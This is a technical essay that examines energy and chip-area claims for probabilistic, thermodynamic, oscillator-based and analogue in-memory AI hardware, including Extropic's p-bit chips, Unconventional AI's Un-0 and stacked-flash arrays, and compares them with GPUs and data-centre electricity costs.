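Suppose a p-bit has a bias of 0.1 and three neighbours in states +1, +1 and −1, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The sum is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so *I*, which is twice the sum, is 1, and the p-bit becomes +1 with a probability of 73%. If the third neighbour flips to +1, *I* rises to 2.6 and the probability to 93%. After enough rounds of updates, each pattern appears with a frequency determined by its energy. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) explains that p-bits that aren't connected to each other can update at the same time. If the p-bits are laid out like a chessboard and connections only join black squares to white ones, a whole round takes two steps, however many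 p-bits there are.

The number of rounds can be a serious problem. If the weight between the two p-bits is 5 instead of 0.5, they agree almost all the time. To get from both being −1 to both being +1, one of them has to flip while the other is still −1, and the chance of that is about 1 in 22,000 per update. Real data tends to produce networks like this. Extropic gives the example that the internet has many pictures of dogs and aeroplanes but very few of anything in between, so a sampler that starts among the dogs may stay there for an extremely long time.

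### How Extropic arrived at 10,000

Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, tried to avoid this trap by borrowing from diffusion models, the image generators that start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step. They chained together several small energy-based models, each of which removes only some of the noise, and called the result a Denoising Thermodynamic Model. Each step's output keeps the next step's output close to it, so the sampler rarely needs to cross between distant clumps of patterns. A single energy-based model of the same kind that produced the whole picture at once needed several orders of magnitude more energy.

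The test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, reduced to pure black and white. Each model in the chain was a grid of 70 by 70 p-bits, and a typical p-bit had 12 neighbours. Of the 4,900 p-bits, 834 held the data and the rest were hidden variables that helped to capture its structure. The researchers simulated the chain on GPUs. They scored the generated pictures by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares their statistics with those of real pictures. Lower scores are better, and zero is a perfect match.

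A chain of eight models, each running for 250 rounds, makes 9.8 million p-bit updates per picture. Jelinčič and colleagues' detailed calculation implies that each update would use about 1.3 femtojoules, or 13 nanojoules per picture. By their formulas, the largest share, about 0.8 femtojoules, goes to sending each p-bit's new state to its neighbours. They had built and measured only one part of the circuit, a random-bit generator made of ordinary transistors, which uses about 0.35 femtojoules per bit. They calculated the rest from the properties of the manufacturing process.

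That wiring figure depends on signalling at about 0.1 volts. At the 0.7 volts or so that ordinary chips use, the same wires would need about 46 times as much energy. The estimate assumes that random circuits tolerate such weak signals across a whole grid of p-bits, but the measurements cover only the generator.

Jelinčič and colleagues write that their calculation "almost certainly underestimates" the energy a complete device would use, and that more detailed designs usually come within a factor of ten of such estimates. One reason for the underestimate is that their model uses simple resistors that can be tuned to any weight, and no such resistors exist. If the true energy were ten times higher, the saving would still be a thousandfold by their measure.

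Their GPU baseline makes a bigger difference. They estimated the energy conventional image generators use by counting the operations needed and dividing by the peak efficiency of Nvidia's old A100 at 32-bit precision. The A100 is rated at 19.5 trillion operations a second on 400 watts, or about 49 billion per joule. This method favours the GPU in one way, since real GPUs rarely reach their peak rating. But an H100 does about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, 29 times as many, and generating tiny black-and-white pictures is unlikely to need 32 bits. Against an H100 at 16 bits, the 10,000-fold saving becomes about 350-fold.

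Picture quality also suffers outside the original test. In *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics*, Wang (2026) reran Extropic's published code on greyscale pictures, using three p-bits per pixel, and got an FID of 107.8 on handwritten digits and 112.8 on clothes. Wang's own simulated oscillator network, with a similar number of weights, scored 27.6 and 80.8. Wang's co-author, Sara Achour, has a stake in the comparison because she is a founder of Unconventional AI.

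### Z1 and a digital rival

Extropic's next chip will allow a better test. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced that summer that the company had finished the design of Z1, with 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 others. It gives a sampling rate of over 50 megahertz and a power draw of under 1 watt, with early access planned for 2027. If every p-bit updates 50 million times a second, the chip makes about 13.5 trillion updates a second, and each takes at most 74 femtojoules. (If only half the p-bits update at each tick, the limit doubles.)

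The real figure may be well below 74 femtojoules, because Extropic gave limits, not measurements. At the limit, an update would take 57 times as much energy as in the 2025 calculation. Longer wires would explain part of the difference. Z1 measures less than 12 millimetres a side, so each p-bit could occupy a square up to 23 micrometres across, whereas the calculation assumed 6 micrometres. Z1 also needs energy to store its weights, distribute its clock and communicate with other chips.

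A digital chip designed only for Gibbs sampling is the obvious competitor, because it too can keep its weights beside the circuits that use them. Aadit and colleagues used reprogrammable digital chips, which are flexible but wasteful. Their smaller machine, with six such chips and 50,653 p-bits, drew 150 to 180 watts while making 2.5 trillion updates a second, or 59 to 71 picojoules per update. They also projected that each section of the network would draw 248 milliwatts at 100 megahertz on a custom digital chip made with a 7-nanometre process. If a section holds about 8,400 p-bits, as on the six-chip machine, and all of them update at that rate, each update takes about 290 femtojoules.

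The table applies these figures to the same clothes pictures, assuming that every sampler needs the same number of updates.

| Sampler | Energy per update | Saving against the A100 at 32 bits | Saving against an H100 at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropic's 2025 calculation | 1.3 femtojoules | 10,000 times | 350 times |
| Z1 at its stated limits | 74 femtojoules | 180 times | 6 times |
| Custom digital chip, projected | about 290 femtojoules | 45 times | 1.5 times |
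| Six reprogrammable chips, measured | 59,000 to 71,000 femtojoules | None | None |

The custom digital chip would come within a factor of four of Z1's limit. However, its p-bits have only 6 neighbours each, compared with 16 for Z1's, so each update does less work. Per connection, Z1 would be about 11 times as efficient. If Z1 turns out to use only a few femtojoules per update, the gap would be far larger and digital samplers would not close it.

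The GPU also does better on small problems than the usual argument about memory suggests. Aadit and colleagues note that the three million weights in their million-p-bit problem take up about 3 megabytes, which fits in the fast memory on a single modern GPU. The GPU then doesn't need to fetch weights from its high-bandwidth memory, so a sampler that keeps its weights in place saves less.

### What Extropic's own hybrid saves

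Jelinčič and colleagues found that adding hidden p-bits to a grid improved the pictures only if each p-bit also gained more connections, and that wider grids needed more rounds of sampling. They see "no good reason" why an easily wired pattern of connections should also suit the structure of real data. *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*, a Quantum Insider article on the paper's journal publication, also lists scaling to larger tasks as unsolved.

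For colour pictures they therefore added a small neural network, which translates between pixels and patterns of p-bits. They tested this hybrid on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures 32 pixels square in ten classes such as ships and cats. A conventional generator of the same quality needed a neural network about ten times as large as the hybrid's. The p-bits therefore replaced about 90% of the digital work, and Jelinčič and colleagues estimate that the whole system would use roughly a tenth of the energy. The saving falls from 10,000-fold to about tenfold because the digital network would still use that tenth even if the p-bits used no energy.

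Jelinčič and colleagues call this a naive first attempt. They trained the network and the p-bits separately, and training them together might shift more of the work to the p-bits.

Other hybrids leave more work on the GPU. In *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026), a probabilistic computer draws the samples, but at every step it passes its current pattern to a neural network on a GPU, which calculates the probabilities for the next pattern. Faster sampling can make each step more useful, so fewer steps may be needed, but the GPU still has to run the network at each one.

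The largest claim comes from *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026), which describes an analogue version of a full-size image generator's network with a digital interface of only 2,560 weights. It puts the theoretical saving at about ten million times. In its tests, the output of one stage matched the reference with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that two sets of numbers point in exactly the same direction. That is encouraging about the internal signals, but a small error at every step can still spoil a picture. The paper concludes that "the remaining work is engineering", but that work includes nearly everything that has made analogue chips less efficient than their designers first estimated.

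### Normal Computing's use of noise

Normal Computing, Gavin Crooks's company, uses continuously varying voltages instead of p-bits. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes hardware that draws samples from bell curves and uses them for linear algebra. If a force of strength *a* pulls the voltage of a single circuit element back towards zero, heat makes the voltage fluctuate with a variance proportional to 1/*a*. Measuring the variance therefore gives the reciprocal of *a* without division. In a network of coupled elements, the same measurement gives the inverse of a whole matrix.

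High precision is hard to reach here too, since estimating a variance to within about 1% takes about 20,000 independent readings. Like the Peking University solver, the method suits equations better than language models. The 2023 paper mentions image generation only as something a modified design might do. The company announced in 2025 that it had sent the design of its first chip, CN101, to the factory.

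Normal Computing argues in *AI inference needs new hardware* that new hardware should run existing models with existing tools, whereas p-bits require users to train new models. Normal Computing competes with Extropic, but Extropic's own plans support the point. Extropic has released software for writing probabilistic programs and described a compiler that turns them into energy-based models for its chips. Extropic's claim of up to 10,000 times the efficiency of GPUs applies only to "the right workloads".

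### Un-0 and coupled oscillators

Unconventional AI released its first model, Un-0, in June 2026. It generates pictures with a network of oscillators, circuits whose voltage rises and falls in a regular cycle. The phase of an oscillator is how far it has got through its cycle, written as an angle. When oscillators influence one another, their phases change according to the Kuramoto equation:

dθᵢ/d*t* = ωᵢ + Σ *K*ᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

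Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator *i*, ωᵢ is its natural speed, and *K*ᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator *j* pulls on it. The *K*ᵢⱼ are the weights that training adjusts.

Suppose two oscillators have the same natural speed and pull on each other with a strength of 1. If the first is at 0° and the second at 90°, the first speeds up by sin 90° = 1 and the second slows down by 1, so the gap between them closes until their phases match. With a strength of −1, they would move apart until they were half a cycle out of step. If the strength is 1 but the second oscillator is naturally faster by 1, the pair settles with the second 30° ahead, because at that angle the first speeds up by sin 30° = 0.5 and the second slows down by 0.5, which makes their speeds equal. If the second were naturally faster by more than 2, they would never lock together.

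Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks*, show how closely a network of oscillators resembles a network of p-bits. When the connections are symmetric and all the oscillators have the same natural frequency, the network moves downhill on an energy function, which is the p-bit formula with cos(θⱼ − θᵢ) in place of *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. But p-bits keep changing state at random, while the oscillators settle towards a resting state that varies only with their starting phases.

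Un-0 starts its oscillators at random phases. According to Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, a smaller group of oscillators is set to a pattern that represents a class, such as shoes or trains, and pulls the others towards a suitable arrangement. After a fixed time, the system reads all the phases and passes them to a decoder, a conventional neural network that turns them into pixels. Users can download two versions of the model from Unconventional's *Un-0* page, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet pictures 64 pixels square.

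All of this ran as a simulation on ordinary digital hardware, so Un-0 is evidence that oscillators can generate pictures but does not yet show how much energy they would use. Unconventional AI compared Un-0's picture quality with that of early versions of today's image generators, and acknowledged that current ones produce better pictures with fewer weights.

Adding oscillators improves image quality slowly. On CIFAR-10, going from 1,024 to 4,096 oscillators lowered the FID (lower is better) from 11.01 to 8.76. This 20% improvement required about 16 times as many connections, because nearly every oscillator connects to every other. On ImageNet, going from 6,656 to 16,384 oscillators lowered the FID from 8.41 to 6.74 and multiplied the connections by about six.

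*Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later improvement on Un-0 by researchers at the University of Rochester and Rice University who have no link to the company. In Un-0, changing the class of picture means changing many connections. Sun and colleagues leave every connection fixed and select the class with one bias per element, which is much easier to do on a physical chip. They built one version from oscillators and another from Ising spins, which in their design are voltages that can take any value between two limits. The table compares their FID scores on CIFAR-10 with Un-0's. They used a slightly different version of FID, so their figures for Un-0 differ a little from the company's.

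| Oscillators or spins | Un-0 | Sun and colleagues, oscillators | Sun and colleagues, spins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 11.16 | 10.86 | 11.57 |
| 2,048 | 9.38 | 8.26 | 7.62 |
| 4,096 | 8.86 | 5.37 | 6.40 |

Their networks also tolerated imperfect hardware well. With connections stored at only 4 or 5 bits and random errors of 5%, training that allowed for these flaws kept the rise in FID below 0.5. Analogue errors seem to matter much less when generating a picture from noise than in multi-step mathematics.

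Two other projects aim to use a physical system's natural behaviour for denoising. In *Generative thermodynamic computing*, Whitelam (2025) trained a model of a noisy physical system so that its natural motion turns noise into structured pictures, without a neural network to guide it. If someone built the system, its heat would supply the randomness. *Diffusion Models in Analog Circuits*, a conference abstract, describes a network of self-adjusting resistors, like those Dillavou and colleagues built, that learns to generate pictures from examples that are gradually turned into noise.

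### The decoder and the wiring

Sun and colleagues estimated the energy of a complete system, which allows a check on the thousandfold goal. They simulated the circuit for a 64-spin network in detail and scaled the results up to 4,096 spins. The spins would settle in 10 to 81 billionths of a second and use about 0.11 microjoules per picture. The decoder needs 86 million multiply-accumulates, which would use about 5 microjoules even on an efficient in-memory chip, so it would account for about 98% of the system's energy.

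On the same figures, the saving shrinks once the decoder is included. A digital chip simulating 4,096 fully connected spins needs about 17 million multiply-accumulates for each small step in time. If it took 80 steps, the number Wang used for a smaller oscillator network, it would need 1.3 billion, which would use about 113 microjoules at the 4-bit peak rating of AMD's MI455X. The analogue core would then be about a thousand times as efficient. But in either case the decoder would use about 7 microjoules more on the same digital chip, so the total would fall from about 120 microjoules to 7.4, a factor of about 16.

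Sun and colleagues also tested how much the spins and oscillators contribute to the pictures. When they removed the oscillators and trained the decoder alone on random inputs, the average FID rose from 5.4 to 10.1. Keeping the oscillators but freezing their connections at random values gave 10.0, hardly better than removing them. Removing the spins raised the score from 6.5 to 18.2. The physical part improves the pictures once it is trained, but a small digital network produces surprisingly good ones on its own.

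The estimate for the core is very uncertain. Wang worked from measurements of an oscillator chip with 1,440 nodes and assumed that each picture takes 10 microseconds. For 3,136 oscillators with 24 connections each, the resulting estimate is 23 microjoules per picture, compared with 7,000 to 79,000 for digital generators. Wang's design needs no decoder because some of its oscillators represent pixels directly, but it has produced only small greyscale pictures.

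Energy grows with the number of connections, and Wang calculates that the 3,136-oscillator network would need about 2,500 microjoules per picture if every oscillator were connected to every other. By the same formula, 4,096 fully connected oscillators would need about 4,200 microjoules, some 38,000 times as much as Sun and colleagues project for a spin network of the same size and 37 times as much as the digital simulation above. The circuits differ, and a faster oscillator would narrow the gap, since Wang allows over a hundred times as long for each picture. But Un-0 is a densely connected oscillator network, so it is closer to the case that Wang considers impractical. Wang concludes that oscillator chips need sparse connections and weights of about 4 bits. Un-0 has not yet been shown to generate good pictures with so few connections.

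### Language

None of these systems generates text. Extropic wrote in 2025 that its next challenge was to combine its small models into something comparable to today's language models, which would require very large chips and new algorithms.

Sampling is a tiny part of the computation in a language model. Llama 3 70B chooses each token from a list of about 128,000, which takes a few hundred thousand simple operations at most, while calculating the probabilities takes 70 billion multiply-accumulates. Eliminating the sampling step would therefore save almost nothing. Extropic argues that its chips suit generative AI because all generative AI is sampling. It accepts that current models do as little sampling as they can, and attributes this to GPUs being bad at it. A probabilistic language model would have to replace the 70 billion multiplications with many rounds of random sampling, and give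 equally good answers.

Its size would also be a difficulty. Z1 has 215,904 adjustable connection weights. Its 269,568 p-bits have 16 neighbours each, which makes about 2.2 million connections, so roughly ten connections seem to share each weight. The cluster of a billion p-bits that Extropic plans to build in 2027 would need about 3,700 chips and hold about 800 million weights, about a fifth as many as Phi-3-mini, the small language model in IBM's simulations. Each of Extropic's weights might contribute more than an ordinary one, since the chip uses it hundreds of times per picture, but nobody has tested this on text.

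Text is also harder than images to model with local connections. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a grid in which each p-bit connects to a few nearby ones captures much of an image's structure. But a word can depend on another word thousands of words earlier, and attention links the two. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti describe how oscillators could carry out attention, with a query synchronising with the keys that match it. Their proposal is theoretical, and every new token would change the connections, whereas Sun and colleagues deliberately kept theirs fixed.

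## How much chip area a large model would need

An analogue array can use very little energy and still need a large chip. Suppose a model has a billion weights and produces one token a second. A digital chip could run it with a single multiplier that does a billion multiply-accumulates a second. An analogue array that keeps its weights in place needs at least a billion devices, which use almost no energy when idle but still take up chip area.

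### A trillion weights on IBM's 2023 chip

The largest models now have about a trillion weights, according to Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Physical Foundation Models*. IBM's speech-recognition chip has 35 million phase-change devices. If each weight takes two of them, one for positive values and one for negative, the chip holds about 17 million weights, the figure Electronics For You gives. A trillion weights would need about 59,000 such chips.

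Real networks needed more devices than that. The speech network used about three per weight. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026), by an IBM and Micron team that includes several of the 2023 chip's designers, puts that chip's capacity at about 9 million weights, with four devices per weight. At that capacity, a trillion weights would need about 112,000 chips.

At 8 bits each, the same weights fill one terabyte. *Managed-Retention Memory* (Legtchenko, Stefanovici and colleagues, 2025) gives the memory of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, as 192 gigabytes, so six would hold the model. Rubin has 288 gigabytes, so four would be enough. Analogue weights are rarely as precise as 8 bits, and at 4 bits the model would fit on two Rubins.

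Area is a better measure than the number of chips. Comparing 59,000 chips with four exaggerates the difference, because a GPU is much larger than IBM's chip and its memory consists of stacked chips. The analogue circuits on IBM's chip cover about 130 square millimetres, so those on 112,000 chips would cover about 15 square metres.

### Why the devices are small and the chips are not

Memristors, which are resistive memory cells, would take up little room on their own. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024) calculated the area needed for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, in *Enabling Energy-Efficient Deployment of Large Language Models on Memristor Crossbar*. On a 14-nanometre process, 4-bit memristors for all the weights would cover 274 square millimetres, about a third of a large GPU die. The cells of ordinary computer memory would cover about 1,650 square millimetres,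 and those of the fast memory inside processors about 27,000.

Wang and colleagues calculate that GPT-3 would need 2,777 chips based on ISAAC, an influential memristor design from 2016. Converters take up most of the area. In a classic grid of 128 by 128 cells, the circuits that turn bits into voltages take 51% of the area and the analogue-to-digital converter takes 45%, even though all 128 columns share one. The memristors take about 2%.

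Larger grids need fewer converters per weight. *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025) points out that a grid's area grows with rows multiplied by columns, while the circuits at its edges grow only with rows plus columns. A 1,024 by 1,024 grid has 16 times as many weights as a 256 by 256 grid and four times as many edge circuits. But in a larger grid, errors from more cells add up in each column, and the voltage drops more along the wires. Leroux and colleagues limited their attention arrays to 64 by 64 because of the voltage drop.

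The cells also have a minimum size, because an analogue device needs enough charge carriers to stay above the noise. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that a true 8 bits requires about 100,000 carriers, and he assumes that each one needs about a cubic nanometre, roughly the space of a molecule. An 8-bit device would then have at least the volume of a cube 46 nanometres wide, while a 5-bit device, with about 1,000 carriers, could fit in a cube 10 nanometres wide. Each extra bit multiplies the volume of an analogue device by four, whereas a digital design needs only one more cell of the same size.

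### Stacking the weights

Narayanan and colleagues reduced the converters' share by putting many layers of weights under one set. They bonded a chip of converters and input circuits onto flash memory, whose cells sit in a tall stack. Each weight uses four flash cells, and the two that carry its value can take any of 16 conductances. In tests, 48 layers worked about equally well, with errors like those of digital weights of 3 to 4 bits. The prototype fits about 25 million weights under 5 square millimetres of circuits. (The 5 counts only the circuits the arrays need, and the test chip itself was larger.)

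The table converts the densities in their comparison of recent chips into the silicon needed for a trillion weights.

| Memory that computes | Weights per square millimetre | Silicon for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Resistive memory, 2025 | 4,000 | 250 square metres |
| IBM's phase-change chip, 2023 | 68,000 | 15 square metres |
| Digital in-memory array, 2026 | 140,000 | 7 square metres |
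| Single-layer flash, 2022 | 420,000 | 2.4 square metres |
| Stacked flash, 2026 | 5 million | 0.2 square metres |

Some of these are small test chips not designed for density, so the 2025 figure in particular is weak evidence of what resistive memory could achieve. The best result, 0.2 square metres, is about three standard 300-millimetre wafers of circuits, plus the flash beneath them. That is more than 200 chips of about 860 square millimetres, the largest size that lithography machines normally print. A data centre could easily house that much silicon.

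The prototype's flash covers only about 0.25 square millimetres, a twentieth of the area of the circuits above it. If designers could shrink the circuits to the same area as the flash, a trillion weights would need about 0.01 square metres. Narayanan and colleagues expect to remove test features and oversized buffers, but they don't predict a twentyfold reduction.

More layers would also raise the density but slow the computation. The chip uses one layer at a time in each array, and each step takes 360 billionths of a second, so using all 48 layers once takes about 17 millionths of a second. Sharing converters between layers saves area, as reusing a digital multiplier does, but leaves most of the weights idle at any moment.

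The prototype does about 4.2 trillion operations per joule, compared with 20 trillion for a single grid on IBM's 2023 chip and 7.6 trillion for Rubin at its 8-bit peak. It is about 75 times as dense as the IBM chip but loses most of that chip's energy advantage in arithmetic. Its remaining energy advantage comes from leaving the weights in place.

### Weights fixed at the factory

Wright and colleagues suggest giving up reprogramming. They argue that developers release new versions of their large models about once a year, so a factory could build each version into hardware. One of their examples is a block of glass with a fine internal structure that bends light in the pattern the network requires. Each weight would take up roughly a cube one wavelength on a side, so at a wavelength of one micrometre, a trillion weights would fit in a cubic centimetre. This estimate is rough, and nobody has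 built such a device at anything like that scale.

Digital designers can fix the weights too, as Taalas did. *TOM* (2026) describes a digital read-only memory for three-valued weights that is about 75% denser than a 3D-stacked memory holding 8.4 megabytes per square millimetre. At two bits per weight, a trillion weights would cover about 0.017 square metres, less than a tenth of the area of the stacked flash. That figure excludes the multipliers, and the weights are less precise.

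Fixing the weights in read-only memory does not reduce the chip area needed for attention, because the numbers used in attention change with every conversation. Wright and colleagues write of this approach that "going to read-only memory only helps so much".

### Storing the conversation

The changing numbers that attention uses are stored in the key-value cache. With Llama 3.1 70B, the cache takes up roughly 30 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens of context, according to *Understanding and Optimizing KV-cache Management for Long-Context LLM Inference* (Najafi Zadeh, 2026). Conversations of that length are now common when models work as agents. In the sessions that *NORmal* (2026) analyses, the average prompt has 223,000 tokens and the longest has 962,000.

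The model reads over 1,000 bytes for each byte it writes, according to Legtchenko and colleagues, which seems to suit memory that wears out only when written. Weights cause no difficulty, since loading a new model every hour for five years would write each cell only about 44,000 times. But a machine that holds 128,000 tokens of context and processes 10,000 new tokens a second would overwrite its whole context memory every 13 seconds, or about 12 million times in five years.

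| Writes a cell survives | How long the memory lasts |
|---|---|
| 100,000 (the most durable ordinary flash) | 15 days |
| 1 million (the low end for metal-oxide cells) | 5 months |
| 1 billion (the high end for metal-oxide cells) | About 400 years |

A larger memory wears out more slowly at the same rate of writing, because each cell is overwritten less often. Some operators already move old context to flash drives and accept the wear. StorageReview's *The Token Efficient Path for Long Context Inference* calls endurance the main constraint on this, and describes a drive rated for three complete overwrites a day. The machine in the example overwrites its 30 gigabytes about 6,600 times a day, so it would need about 66 terabytes of such drives to stay within the rating.

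Legtchenko and colleagues conclude that existing resistive and phase-change products wear out too soon to store context, although the underlying technologies could last long enough. Manufacturers have designed these cells to keep data for ten years or more, which makes them wear faster. Context needs to be stored for hours or days at most, so cells designed for that could survive many more writes. This would be ordinary digital memory, and a GPU could use it as easily as an analogue chip could.

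Computing with context inside analogue arrays also introduces noise. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Selective KV Cache Protection*, simulated this noise using errors measured on hundreds of chips. Across nine language models, average perplexity, which measures how unsure a model is about the next token, rose from 11.1 to 33.9. Errors in the first few tokens and the most recent ones were the most harmful. Keeping 8 early tokens and the latest 120 in digital memory lowered perplexity to 12.0. Most entries are still written to analogue cells, so wear remains a problem.

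The gain cells that Leroux and colleagues proposed can be rewritten far more often, but they take up a lot of space. By their estimate, one attention head (a unit that does its own comparison of the tokens) needs 0.5 square millimetres to hold 1,024 tokens. The smallest GPT-2, with only 124 million weights, has 144 heads, so it would need 72 square millimetres. Holding 128 times as many tokens would take about 9,200 square millimetres, more than the area of ten of the largest printable chips. Stacking the cells in layers would reduce the chip area. *FCDC* (2026) proposes ferroelectric capacitors instead, which keep their charge without power and so don't need refreshing, but its results come from circuit models.

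### A*STAR's language model on one chip

Wang and colleagues designed a chip that avoids both the crowding and the wear. It has two kinds of grid. The dense grid only stores weights, at two bits per memristor. The chip reads it one column at a time, like ordinary memory, so it needs only simple converters, each shared by thousands of cells. The computing grid does the multiplying, and the chip loads weights into it as needed.

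The computing grid contains ordinary resistors with fixed values of 1 and 2, which switches turn on and off. To multiply a weight *w* by an activation of 78, the chip first writes 78 in base 7 with digits from −3 to 3. The digits are 2, −3 and 1, because 2 × 49 − 3 × 7 + 1 = 78. The grid then works through them:

1. It multiplies *w* by 2, giving 2*w*.
2. Digital circuits multiply that by 7, giving 14*w*, and the grid's next result, −3*w*, brings the total to 11*w*.
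3. They multiply by 7 again, giving 77*w*, and the last digit adds *w* to make 78*w*.

Neither number has to be stored in a resistor, so the same grid can compute attention, and nothing wears out. BERT-Large, an early language model with about 340 million weights, scored almost the same in a simulation of the chip as on a GPU.

A*STAR's *Greener crossbars for large language models* (2026) reports 39 times less area and 18 times less energy than traditional memristor grids, but these two figures come from different comparisons. Compared with grids that store one bit per cell, the design needs 39 times less area and 3 times less energy. Compared with grids that store several bits per cell, it needs 6 times less area and 18 times less energy.

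The design used about a third as much energy as Nvidia's A100 on BERT-Large. Nvidia's newer Rubin has nearly five times the A100's peak efficiency, though the simulated chip also assumes an old 32-nanometre process. Calling the design "one chip" is also generous, because Wang and colleagues allow up to 128 stacked layers of 100 square millimetres each. That totals 12,800 square millimetres, or about 15 of the largest ordinary chips.

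The design saves area by moving the weights instead of keeping them in place. It stores them in dense memory and reuses a small number of computing circuits, as a GPU does, but the weights travel much shorter distances. Because the weights move, the design saves only a modest amount of energy.

### The brain gives every synapse its own device

In the brain, by contrast, each of roughly 10¹⁴ synapses both stores a connection strength and applies it, so the weights never move. The brain's volume is a little over a litre, or about 10 cubic micrometres per synapse, including wiring and cell bodies.

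At 5 million weights per square millimetre, 10¹⁴ weights in stacked analogue flash would cover 20 square metres. If the assembly were 50 micrometres thick, as Wright and colleagues assume for flash memory, it would fill one litre. That ignores cooling, packaging and the wires between chips, and the connections would fall far short of the brain's three-dimensional wiring. Even so, the machine's size would probably be a smaller obstacle than the cost of making 20 square metres of circuits.

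Brains and chips differ most in speed. A neuron fires at most about 1,000 times a second, and on average less than once, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is slow to save power. By his estimate, a machine with a device for every synapse would use about 10 watts at the brain's top speed, 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts at a billion cycles a second. A 10-megawatt machine the size of a brain would be hotter than the surface of the sun. For a given amount of power, a designer can therefore have a huge memory that works slowly or a small one that works fast. Cannell thinks the huge, slow memory is better for a machine that learns, because such a machine has to keep what it has experienced.

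He also worked out how many GPUs it would take to do the brain's task. One GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's pace, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the network, and together they could run 1,000 copies of it. Running only one copy would therefore take 1,000 times more arithmetic hardware than it could use, but 1,000 copies sharing one set of weights would need only one GPU each. Evolution couldn't share hardware between minds this way because brains can't share weights.

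### When each design pays

The choice depends on how many users share the weights. If a trillion-weight model uses every weight for every token, the stacked flash arrays would use about 0.5 joules per token on the multiplications. Rubin at its peak rating would need 0.13 to 0.26 joules for the same arithmetic, depending on the number of bits. But fetching a trillion 4-bit weights takes about 28 joules at the energy Olgun and colleagues measured for the H200's memory.

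| Users sharing each fetch | GPU energy per token | Stacked flash energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 28 joules | 0.5 joules |
| 10 | About 3 joules | 0.5 joules |
| 100 | 0.4 to 0.5 joules | 0.5 joules |

These figures leave out attention and communication for both types of hardware. The middle row corresponds to Vartziotis and colleagues' estimate for real use, where each token fetches the equivalent of a tenth of the weights. In that row, the analogue arrays use about a sixth of the energy.

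The flash arrays would not save hardware. At full speed, the 0.2 square metres of arrays would do about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, the peak rate of three to seven Rubin GPUs. Each Rubin has two processor dies close to the largest printable size, so the arrays would cover roughly 17 to 35 times as much area as the GPUs' processors. The difference in cost would be smaller, because the GPUs also need memory stacks, rarely reach their peak rate, and use dies made with a newer and more expensive process.

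A device for every weight makes the most sense when a model has many weights and a single user runs it slowly but constantly. A robot running its own copy of the trillion-weight model at 10 tokens a second would use about 280 watts to fetch the weights from GPU memory, whereas flash arrays would use only about 5 watts for the arithmetic. The arrays would be working at about 0.02% of their capacity. Mixture-of-experts models also suit this design, because they store all their weights but use only a small fraction of them for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them per token.

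Reusing the same hardware for many weights is useful when demand is heavy or varied. A GPU can fill its batches with requests from many users, and it can load a different model when demand changes. An analogue array dedicated to one model is idle whenever nobody is using that model. It is also hard to keep busy with few users, because each conversation uses only one layer at a time. A single conversation with an 80-layer model leaves the arrays for at least 79 layers idle. A laboratory that runs thousands of copies of its best model and replaces it every few months therefore has the least to gain from giving each weight its own device.

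## What cheaper computing energy would change, and how soon

Saving energy is worth the price of the energy saved, or more if an operator can't buy enough. The physicist Steven Byrnes thought the cost of energy was too small to matter much, even for a machine that matched a human brain but drew 1,000 times the power. The brain uses about 20 watts, so the machine would use about 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $2 an hour, well below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

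The factor of 1,000 is reasonable, since 20 kilowatts is close to the earlier estimate for fetching a brain's worth of weights on an H100. But the conclusion depends on this factor, because a machine that needed a megawatt would use $100 of electricity an hour.

Byrnes also expected the world to run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity for them, since chips are much harder to make than solar cells. Cannell largely agreed, but he thought energy efficiency was extremely important for robots. He also pointed out that the world generates less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough to run fewer than 250 million 20-kilowatt machines.

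### Electricity's share of the bill

Epoch AI estimates that a typical American AI data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, including the purchase of the servers and buildings, spread over their useful lives. Electricity accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7%. This assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, and that the site draws 1.14 watts for every watt the equipment uses.

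By the same figures, Byrnes's machine would cost $170,000 a year for its 20-kilowatt share of the data centre, or about $19 for every hour of the year. Electricity accounts for about $1.35 of that. Byrnes was right that the electricity would cost less than a worker, but the hardware would cost more than twice the federal minimum wage.

Epoch AI also gives totals for shorter and longer server lifetimes, which imply that servers and networking account for roughly $6 billion of the $8.5 billion. The table shows how little a saving in electricity reduces the total if other costs stay the same.

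| What changes | Yearly cost of the site | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $8.50 billion | None |
| The computers need a tenth of the electricity | $7.97 billion | 6% |
| The computers need a thousandth of the electricity | $7.91 billion | 7% |
| Electricity is free, but servers and networking cost 10% more | $8.51 billion | None |

Cutting computing energy a thousandfold would therefore save little more money than cutting it tenfold, and a new chip that costs 10% more than a GPU for the same work would cancel the whole saving.

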